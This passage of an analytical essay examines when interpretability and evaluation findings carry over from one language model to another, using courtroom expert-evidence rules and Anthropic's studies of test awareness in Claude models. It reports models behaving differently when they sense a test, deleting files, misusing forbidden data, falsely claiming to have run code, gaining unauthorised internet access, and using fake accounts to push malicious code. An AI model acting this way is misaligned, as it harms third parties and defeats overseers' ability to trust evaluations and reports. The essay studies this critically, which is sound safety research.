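The Qwen figures show that an extrapolation can be badly wrong. A power law drawn through the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters has a k of about 0.18 and predicts an AUROC of about 0.95 at 32 billion, but Manek measured 0.73.

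The location of the signal also changed. The best layer was 97% of the way through the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, but only 2% of the way through the one with 14 billion. A researcher who assumed that its relative position would stay the same would have looked at the wrong end of the larger model.

Manek's results contradict the broad claim that size predicts evaluation awareness across model families. But they do not refute the trend in the models that Chaudhary and colleagues kept, because he tested Gemma 2, whereas they tested Gemma 3, and his largest model had 32 billion parameters.

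It is also uncertain how much a high AUROC reveals about behaviour. The highest in Manek's study, 0.873, came from a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. When he asked that model whether prompts came from a test or from real use, it was right 50.8% of the time, counting only the replies he could interpret. The probe had found a difference in the activations between the two kinds of prompt, but the model could not report it or did not use it.

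A proponent could still claim that a frontier model's activations probably differ between test prompts and ordinary ones. The best AUROC was at least 0.66 in ten of Manek's 11 models. In Gemma 2 27B, it was close enough to chance that picking the best layer might explain the result. The evidence does not support a specific figure for the frontier model, or the claim that it must be more aware of tests than smaller models.

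To support a figure, the proponent would need a published curve with its margin of error, fitted to models of several sizes within each family, and a successful prediction for a larger model, made before anyone had measured that model. Researchers could attempt this without access to a private model. Hollinsworth and colleagues have fitted deception probes to an open model with 397 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the largest model behind the proposed law.

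## Claude models studied directly

A company can study its own model directly instead of drawing conclusions from someone else's. Anthropic examines the internals of the Claude models it sells and publishes some of the results in research papers and in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. In this work, the studied model and the target model have the same name. But a conclusion can still go beyond the evidence if it covers prompts that nobody examined, behaviour outside tests, or a later version of the model.

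### Sparse autoencoders, from one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate those concepts. Researchers train it to rewrite a layer's activations x as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once:

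f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here f lists the strength of each feature, ReLU turns negative values into zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ∑fᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of many features.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the features "bridge", "tower" and "London" have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If both activations are 0.7, the autoencoder can reconstruct them from "bridge" and "tower" at strength 0.7 each, or from "London" at strength 1. Both reconstructions are exact, but the strengths add up to 1.4 for "bridge" and "tower" and 1 for "London", so training favours "London".

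In 2023, Anthropic researchers used this method to find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer. Many people doubted that it would work on a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders had learned only from text. Strengthening a feature changed Claude's behaviour in ways that fitted the feature's apparent meaning.

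This successfully replicated the method at scale. Templeton and colleagues still had to train new autoencoders to learn which features Claude 3 Sonnet has, because they could not have worked them out from the one-layer model. The extracted features also may not capture everything in a model's activations. A few weeks later, OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. When its researchers ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed from those features, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

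Such features are also not necessarily the best way to monitor a model. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test on an open-weight Gemma model in which ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, including requests of an unfamiliar kind. Probes built from sparse-autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests, and the team decided to put less effort into the method. But a linear probe can find only a property that somebody has thought to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expect that forming the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, and they use features mainly to form hypotheses.

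### How an attribution graph works

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it adds numbers using a rough estimate and a table of last digits.

To make a graph, the researchers first build a partial replacement for the model. Ameisen and colleagues had developed the technique on an 18-layer model. The replacement resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what the model's neurons do rather than to reconstruct activations. The version for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers.

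The replacement makes mistakes, so for each prompt the researchers add *error nodes*, which contain the difference between the replacement's activations and Haiku's. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another's input is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. The graph consists of all these effects, from the words of the prompt to the answer. The researchers delete the weak effects and group by hand the features with related meanings.

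"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". This suggests that the model did not simply recall a similar sentence it had memorised. A shortcut that skips Texas operates alongside this path.

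These findings describe the replacement model, and the researchers tested them by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also traced a prompt about Oakland, took the California features from it, and put them in place of the Texas features. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

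The swap is the best evidence, because Haiku could not have given that answer if the Texas features had been irrelevant. Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of their other checks are weaker evidence. They hold the early layers at fixed values during an intervention, so certain effects on features must match the graph even if the graph is wrong. This problem does not apply to effects on Haiku's answer.

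### One prompt and all the others

The researchers call their examples "existence proofs", meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in at least one context. They gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample covering a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

This makes it hard to generalise even to prompts of the same kind. Suppose a team traces 400 questions about capitals and can read only 100 of the graphs, all of which show two-step reasoning. The share of two-step reasoning among the 400 could be anything from 25% to 100%, because the questions with unreadable graphs may be the ones that Haiku answers in some other way.

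Lindsey and colleagues faced this problem when studying poetry. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku activates features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it begins the next line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. Either Haiku plans only some of its rhymes or the replacement model lacks features for the other planned words, and the graphs can't be used to tell which.

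Sometimes the mechanism gives a reason to generalise. The team also examined a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Features for those biases were active in every dialogue between a human and the assistant, including ones that had nothing to do with the biases. These features received input directly from features that represent the dialogue format. Since any new dialogue has that format, a researcher could reasonably expect the same features to be active in it.

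Researchers can also generalise by looking for the same features and connections in graphs of different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues think this method underestimates how widely a mechanism operates, because the replacement model may represent one concept with several features. Using it, they found that Haiku uses language-independent features more than a smaller, less capable model does, so a study of the smaller model would have understated how much Haiku shares features across languages.

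The graphs are much weaker evidence that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking it safe. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the method would expose the danger one time in five. If the method finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 8%.

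### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it used evidence from inside the model to assess whether its good behaviour in alignment tests would carry over to real use. It might not have, because the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The strength of such awareness follows no consistent trend with size among open-weight models, so outsiders could not have estimated it for Claude from those models.

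Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent awareness of testing. Four were sparse-autoencoder features that had become more active on alignment tests during training. Anthropic labelled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Six were other features with related themes, such as "living in a simulation or dream". The researchers made the last four by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. For example, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

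They then steered the model away from each direction in turn and counted misaligned actions, such as deleting incriminating files before a compliance check:

| Test | How often the normal model mentioned testing | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
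| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A honeypot is a scenario that offers the model an apparent chance to do wrong unnoticed. Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also steered the model away from ten random features, at the same strength they used for the other autoencoder features. The model then took no misaligned actions on the honeypots.

In a separate set of 50 longer simulated conversations, suppressing some of the directions again increased bad behaviour. In one conversation, the model had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with the "fake or suspicious content" direction suppressed, it trained on the data to improve its score and wrote that this violated policy. The added misbehaviour was mostly going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and the model did not start pursuing harmful goals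 of its own.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but also that the model is "genuinely fairly aligned". The random controls give the first conclusion good support on the honeypots. But the researchers chose the steering strengths by trial and error, so the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. A direction might also combine awareness of testing with something about ethics, although Anthropic thinks this unlikely because the contrasting prompts never mentioned good or bad conduct.

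For the second conclusion, Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions on about 11% of the honeypots. No suppressed version of Sonnet 4.5 exceeded this rate, but 9 out of 100 and 11 out of 100 are too close to distinguish. The research-sabotage test is more convincing, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved on it over 40% of the time. Even this comparison depends on steering having removed most of the newer model's awareness. Steering made the model mention testing less often, but some awareness may have remained and kept its behaviour good.

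For almost every direction, steering stopped an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, saved before training had finished, from mentioning tests at all. The snapshot's misbehaviour also rose more than the finished model's, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic inferred that later training had improved the model in ways unrelated to test awareness. Another possible explanation is that test awareness had become harder to suppress. Either way, two snapshots of one model gave substantially different results in the same experiment.

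Anthropic also compared versions by exaggerating the difference between them. For each possible next token, the researchers added the change in its score from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 to the Sonnet 4.5 score, so a score that had risen from 1 to 2 became 3. In a scenario where the model had to find $200,000 in revenue or be replaced, the exaggerated version began by objecting that the scenario "is designed to pressure me". This method can reveal a tendency too weak to appear in ordinary answers, but it does not show how often the tendency affects them.

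### A different instrument for later models

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. It ran the experiment again when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and also measured whether the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports such unspoken suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

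By then Anthropic had begun to use a new kind of tool that turns activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes its developed form. One language model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second model reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model registered that it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

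These descriptions are easier to read than a graph of features but harder to trust. Training rewards reconstruction, so a false sentence can earn the reward if the second model has learned what that sentence stands for. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this risk. Some autoencoders started with implausible descriptions, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs, and others started with plausible ones. Training raised the share of plausible descriptions in the first group only from 0.08% to 0.7%, and lowered it in the second from 21% to 7.6%. Applying this result to Anthropic's much larger models would itself be an extrapolation. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, adds that the descriptions depend on which layer the researchers read, and recommends independent checks before treating a repeated theme as a finding.

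Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave this tool to an investigator built on Claude, as it had for Claude Opus 5. The investigator reviewed transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning and looked for places where the internal descriptions differed from what the model wrote. Claude sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed them.

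In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs. The decoded descriptions at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript confirms this reading, because the model had no way to run code in that session. In another case, the model advised a lonely user well for many simulated months, while the descriptions referred to a graded exercise that nobody had mentioned. That reading has less support, although much later the model did write that the scenario might be a test of its consistency.

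Anthropic grouped the findings into ten patterns, called them consistent with what it had seen in earlier models, and found no sign of significant misalignment. The patterns show that test awareness does not always improve behaviour. When the descriptions indicated that the model thought the setting was fake, it sometimes behaved well anyway and sometimes took an unauthorised action or complied with a request it should have refused.

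Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again a single model, followed on November 9, 2026, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced. For this model, a judge scored the investigator's findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness meant that the internal descriptions linked the awareness to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the share of audit transcripts that reached this level:

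| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is sound. Anthropic had measured the effect on Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the awareness and counting what changed. For Mythos 5.1, its analysis of internals consists of decoded descriptions with no such intervention. A judge's opinion that awareness influenced a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment in which the choice changes. The newer method covers many more kinds of hidden reasoning, but it does not replace the older one.

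### From one version to the next

Anthropic often assesses a new model by what has changed since the last one. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose a very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

Such reasoning saves work, but the new conclusion depends on the old one. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic had raised its rating of its models' alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The model's internals had given no reason to doubt the earlier rating, but its behaviour outside the alignment tests did. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the rating for Mythos 5.2 remained low in November, and tentatively agrees with it.

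All the activations in the Mythos 5.1 analysis came from an early snapshot of the model, while most of the card's other tests used the finished model. The snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 had reacted so differently to suppression that Anthropic had reason to expect a difference between versions of Mythos 5.1 too. Later training may not have changed the patterns Anthropic found, but confirming this would require reading the finished model's activations on the same transcripts.

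An outside experiment shows how soon a finding about one version can fail to hold for the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Claude models in a programming environment that invited cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%, but Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. Four days before Fable 5.2 came out, peralice had published a post arguing that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested.

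peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from two days or so of work on one environment, chosen because it seemed the most revealing. Still, the fall from 34% to 7% is large, and anyone who had carried the conclusion about 5.1 over to 5.2 would have been wrong in that environment.

### From tests to real use

In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that refusing because something looks like a test "is likely to be rare in deployment", as quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*. Later measurements support the idea that real use looks different to the model. Using natural language autoencoders, Anthropic found signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations on its website.

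Real users probably won't provoke many needless refusals, but if the model behaves well partly because it is aware of being tested, they also won't get that benefit. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, and that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant awareness of being tested, which the model did not always put into words. It also found internal signs that the model registered some of its reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

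A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an error in the setup had connected the models to the internet. A model that believes nothing is real has one less reason to be cautious. Anthropic has since added a measure of harmful actions taken under that belief, and Mythos 5.1 did significantly better on it than Mythos 5.

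The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Mythos 5, although the institute had deliberately enabled internet access. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

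The two organisations found in their investigations that newer Claude models behaved better, but they disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two explanations: better training, or the newer models recognising the evaluation. Repeating the test would not show which is right, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in the test and differ only about deployment. Suppressing the newer models' awareness of being tested might show this, but it requires access to their activations.

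### The developer as witness

Rule 702 does not bar an expert for working for a party with an interest in the outcome. The opposing party can question her and call another expert to examine the same data. But that second expert usually has only what Anthropic chose to publish about Claude's internals.

Outsiders can check much of the models' behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an unreleased Claude snapshot and OpenAI's GPT-5 as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It examined whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell evaluation from deployment. Fortune (2025) reported that two outside organisations, as well as Anthropic, had noticed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. Such work can confirm that a model mentions being tested, but not that a particular feature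 grew during training or that suppressing it has the effect Anthropic reported.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. A review of documents can detect a missing number or an unexplained change of method. But a fully documented experiment may still contain an error that only someone with access to the model could find. Cooney and colleagues found such an error when they reran the code for the Llama deception probe.

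Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. They disclosed these terms and expect different ones in future. A review on these terms can test whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its report, but not whether the report is accurate.

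Access matters even when the developer is candid. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

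## What an inference from one model to another needs

An argument from one language model to another rests on four premises:

1. The finding holds in the studied model.
2. The target model is like the studied model in the respects on which the finding depends.
3. Nothing else about the target model defeats the finding.
4. The conclusion is no stronger than the first three premises allow.

The argument from infant mice to an electrician had the same structure, with animals and people in place of models. A single false premise undermines such an argument.

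### Where the inference can fail

An inference from one model to another needs a finding that holds in the studied model, though people often take this for granted. Joiner's experts cited a study of Italian capacitor workers, but the researchers had found no grounds for linking the workers' lung cancers to the plant. The study therefore contained no finding to apply to Joiner, however closely his exposure resembled the workers'. Similarly, the 96% detection rate reported for Apollo Research's deception probe was too high even for the model it came from. A critic can look for such errors without access to the target model, so checking the original finding is a sensible place to start.

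To argue that two models are alike in the relevant respects, the proponent has to know what the finding depends on. The plaintiffs in *Rider* could not explain why bromocriptine would act like other ergot drugs, so the court could not tell whether the drugs' shared chemical structure mattered.

The deception probes that the UK AI Security Institute fitted to 31 open-weight models have no such theory behind them either, but they did better than chance in every model. This is evidence that the probes depend on something many models share, even if nobody can say what it is. The result is weaker evidence about a model whose parameters are private. A sample supports conclusions about a population only if it represents that population, and as Trott points out, nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. He also mentions a hypothesis that larger models trained on more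 data represent things more similarly. If it is right, results from the largest open models should carry over to frontier models better than results from small models do.

Two models can be alike in all the relevant respects and still differ in some way that interferes with the result. In *Engilis*, the expert had not ruled out obesity as a contributing cause of the patient's cancer. Something also interfered when Bakker and Louizos's transferred probes worked on GPT-OSS-20B for one task but failed on another. Nobody can list every possible interference in advance, so a fair standard requires the proponent to address the obvious ones. Courts apply a similar standard to alternative causes.

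Acting on a finding can create an interference. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the philosopher Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Trott retells Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village. The water let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first almost everyone gained. But landowners then had to clear the first crop quickly, so they rented harvesting machines, and poorer villagers lost their wages. Similarly, a developer who penalises a model whenever a probe detects a lie may teach the model to evade the probe, so the probe's accuracy before that training is poor evidence of its accuracy afterwards.

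Finally, the conclusion may go further than the evidence allows, even when the experiments are sound. Larrazet's experiment with bromocriptine supported Globetti's claim about a heart attack but not the *Rider* plaintiffs' claim about strokes. Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments support the claim that GPT-J uses a helix when it adds, but not the claim that it uses the Clock algorithm.

The premises must also be true together. If the first three are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%. If each is 70% likely, it is 34%. In *Joiner*, the dissenting appeals judge wanted courts to examine each step of an expert's reasoning separately. This would catch a single bad step, but a judge who did only this could approve a series of probable steps that leads to an improbable conclusion. This is the reverse of Justice Stevens's point that weak studies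 can be strong together. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to multiply the probabilities, but a judge does not, because Rule 702 concerns the reliability of an opinion rather than its truth.

### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers need information about the target to check whether it is suitably similar to the studied model and whether anything in it interferes. If they can get enough of that information, they may not need the studied model. The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised this problem about experiments on animals, and Steel calls it the extrapolator's circle.

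Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple version. Suppose researchers find that X causes Y in one population by way of Z. To show that the same mechanism operates in a second population, they check whether X affects Z there and whether Z affects Y. But if both hold, they already know that X causes Y there, and the first study adds nothing.

The best evidence that a deception probe works on a frontier model would be a test in which it detected most of a set of known lies by that model. Such a test would make the results from open-weight models unnecessary, but a proponent who lacks one has to explain why those results apply to the frontier model.

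One way to avoid the circle is to assume that two cases are alike until someone finds a difference. Steel calls this simple induction and thinks it inadequate. Trott explains that this assumption makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least about the target. A company could then make extrapolation to its model easier to justify by publishing less about it. Courts similarly refuse to presume that an expert is reliable.

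A researcher can also treat the finding only as a hypothesis and test it in the target model. Merullo and colleagues did this when they used the name circuit in GPT-2 small as a guide to GPT-2 medium. They learned what to look for from the small model, but their evidence about the larger one came from their own experiments. This approach doesn't help people who can't experiment on the target.

According to *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal research, any solution must explain both how extrapolation can work despite relevant differences and how researchers can establish that a model is suitable when they know only a little about the target. The paper proposes comparative process tracing, which Steel also defends. Researchers first work out the steps by which a cause has its effect in the studied case, then compare the two cases only at the steps where an important difference is likely.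 A late step is especially informative if every earlier difference that matters would also show up there.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers had not found that it did so in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Testing aflatoxin on people would have been unethical, so researchers had to decide whether humans were more like rats or mice.

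Animals process aflatoxin in two phases. The first phase was similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, a product of the poison also bound to DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, which researchers also saw in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was a better guide to humans than the mouse, without tracing the whole path from aflatoxin to cancer in people. Trott notes that part of this evidence compared cells inside living rats with human cells in a dish, so the setting could account for some of the difference.

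The method works only if researchers know where to look for differences. Toxicologists had good reason to examine how each species processes a chemical. Interpretability researchers have less experience, but they know some of the ways models differ. For example, some models treat a number as a single token while others split it into digits, which could change how they add.

Outsiders can sometimes compare models by their answers alone. Suppose that a frontier model adds by combining a rough estimate with a table of last digits, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, and that the estimate is the less reliable part. When the model gets a sum wrong without writing out its steps, its answer should usually be off by a multiple of ten. An outsider could collect wrong answers and check whether they fit this pattern. A different pattern would count against the hypothesis, and a matching one would give it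 some support, though another mechanism might produce the same errors.

No such test is available for a probe, because a probe reads activations in the middle of the process. Two models can give the same false answer even if their activations represent lying in very different ways. A developer can measure the probe's false-alarm rate on the target model directly, because that requires only honest answers, which are plentiful. It then has to extrapolate only the detection rate, and can check that on the kinds of lie that have caused trouble in other models, such as hiding what the model knows about a user. That check requires some known lies from the target, but not a complete account of how it deceives.

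Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method helps with predictions. In the aflatoxin case, the exposure and the cancers had already occurred, and researchers wanted to know whether one had caused the other. *Joiner* was a similar case. An economist who wants to predict the effect of a new policy has no outcome in the target to examine yet. Khosrowi thinks statistical data from the target cannot make up for this, and suggests that economists may need qualitative evidence.

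Most claims about frontier models are predictions about how a model will behave or whether a probe will detect its future lies. AI developers are better placed than economists to test their predictions, because they can run a model thousands of times before releasing it. But if the model recognises these trials as tests, its behaviour in them may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

### Reweighting a result

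When researchers know how the target differs, they can sometimes correct for the difference. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of when this is possible, which they call transportability. In the simplest case, the formula is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = ∑ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over every value of z

The star marks the target population, and do(x) means that someone sets x deliberately. The letter z stands for a characteristic that changes the effect and is more common in one population than in the other. The first factor comes from an experiment on the studied population, and the second from observing how common each value of z is in the target, so nobody has to repeat the experiment there.

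Khosrowi uses the example of smaller school classes, which may help pupils more when their teachers are good. Suppose smaller classes raise test scores by 10 points with good teachers and by 2 with weak teachers. If 75% of the teachers in the experiment were good, the average gain was 8 points. In a district where only 25% are good, the formula predicts a gain of 4 points.

The same arithmetic applies to a probe. Suppose a probe catches 90% of a model's false statements and 40% of its deceptive omissions. If 80% of the deception in the test consists of false statements, the overall detection rate is:

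0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

If false statements make up only 30% of the target's deception, the rate is:

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%

An expert who applied the 80% figure to the target would greatly overstate the probe's value, even if the probe works equally well on each kind of deception in both models. If nobody knows the target's mix of deception types, the probe's rate there could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

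The calculation is correct only if both rates are the same in the target model. If the probe catches just 20% of omissions in the target, the overall rate falls to 41%. On one of the *Liars' Bench* tests, the probe's score on Mistral was close to its score on Llama but far from its score on Gemma.

Khosrowi explains the problem by distinguishing three ways in which populations can differ. A characteristic may be more common in one of them, its influence may be stronger or weaker, or the causes may be connected differently. Reweighting corrects only for how common the characteristic is. He writes the effect of an extra unit of schooling as:

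effect = b + gW

Here b is the basic effect, W is a characteristic such as the amount of extra tuition, and g is the influence of that characteristic. Suppose that in the experiment b is 1, g is 2, and pupils receive 3 units of tuition, so the effect is 7. If pupils in the target receive 1 unit, reweighting predicts an effect of 3. But in Khosrowi's example, pupils in the target look down on classmates who need extra tuition, which damages those classmates' confidence. If that makes g equal to −2, the real effect is −1, so schooling lowers performance. To rule this out, researchers would have to learn g in the target, so they would face the circle again.

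Even the mix of different kinds of deception is hard to learn, because people can count only the deception they discover. Suppose a model deceives its users 1,000 times, with 300 false statements and 700 omissions, and the probe catches 270 of the false statements and 280 of the omissions. A developer who counted only the caught cases would think the mix was about half and half, and would estimate a detection rate of about 65% instead of 55%. The developer could correct the counts by dividing each by its detection rate, but only if those rates were already known for the target model. Reporting the rate for each kind of deception separately is usually better, because readers can then see which figure they would be relying on.

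### A European rule on comparing models

European regulators have already had to decide when evidence about one model may be used in place of evidence about another. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or humans losing control of a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet these obligations. A company that signs the Code can skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

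The conditions for this status correspond fairly well to the four premises:

| Premise | Conditions in the Code |
|---|---|
| The finding holds in the studied model | The reference model has passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has its report, or the model was on the market before the Code came out. The company knows the model well and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. |
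| The target is alike in the relevant respects | The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It has no known difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. |
| Nothing else defeats the finding | The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk materially greater. |
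| The conclusion is no stronger than this | The status covers one systemic risk at a time, and the company must leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty. |

The company has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, so it bears the burden, as the proponent does under Rule 702. The EU rule also largely avoids the extrapolator's circle, because the company has both models and can run quick benchmarks on the new one without repeating the whole assessment. This is close to Steel's advice to compare only certain steps, although a benchmark measures what a model can do rather than how it does it.

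If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Research has no equivalent rule, so when Cooney and colleagues corrected the 96% figure for the Llama probe, nobody had a duty to revise the conclusions that relied on it.

The weakest part of the rule is its reference to "known" differences, because a company that has not looked for differences may not know of any. *Joiner* treats that kind of silence as a failure to meet the burden. Samwald and colleagues limit the problem by requiring benchmarks, a search for risks and a safety margin, but all three could fail to account for a small change in a model's tendencies. For instance, a capability test would probably not have revealed the difference peralice found in how Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 respond to a mention of a benchmark.

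Two unofficial web versions of the Code, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* and Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), leave architecture and access to tools out of the list of differences. The official PDF includes both, and Zacherl, who helped to draft the Code, tells readers to rely on it.

The exemption for older models is also generous. A company may use a model released before July 2025 as a reference even if it never had the full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Newer reference models must have completed the assessment, so one that had only part of it apparently cannot serve as the reference for its successor. This would prevent a company from extending one old result through a long series of slightly different models.

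The main benefit of the status is an exemption from outside scrutiny. For the risk in question, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model either, as Zacherl's version also confirms. The exemption saves effort when the two models are alike, but it keeps out the people most likely to find a difference the company has missed.

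### Objections to borrowing a courtroom rule

Judges screen experts partly because jurors may be unable to tell a good scientific argument from a bad one. Scientific reviewers usually can, which is a good reason not to give anyone a judge's power to exclude a research paper. But reviewers still need to see the reasoning. When Teitelbaum said that he put the studies together in his mind, another toxicologist could check that step no better than a juror could. Many of the people who use interpretability results, such as executives, officials and journalists, are also in much the same position as jurors.

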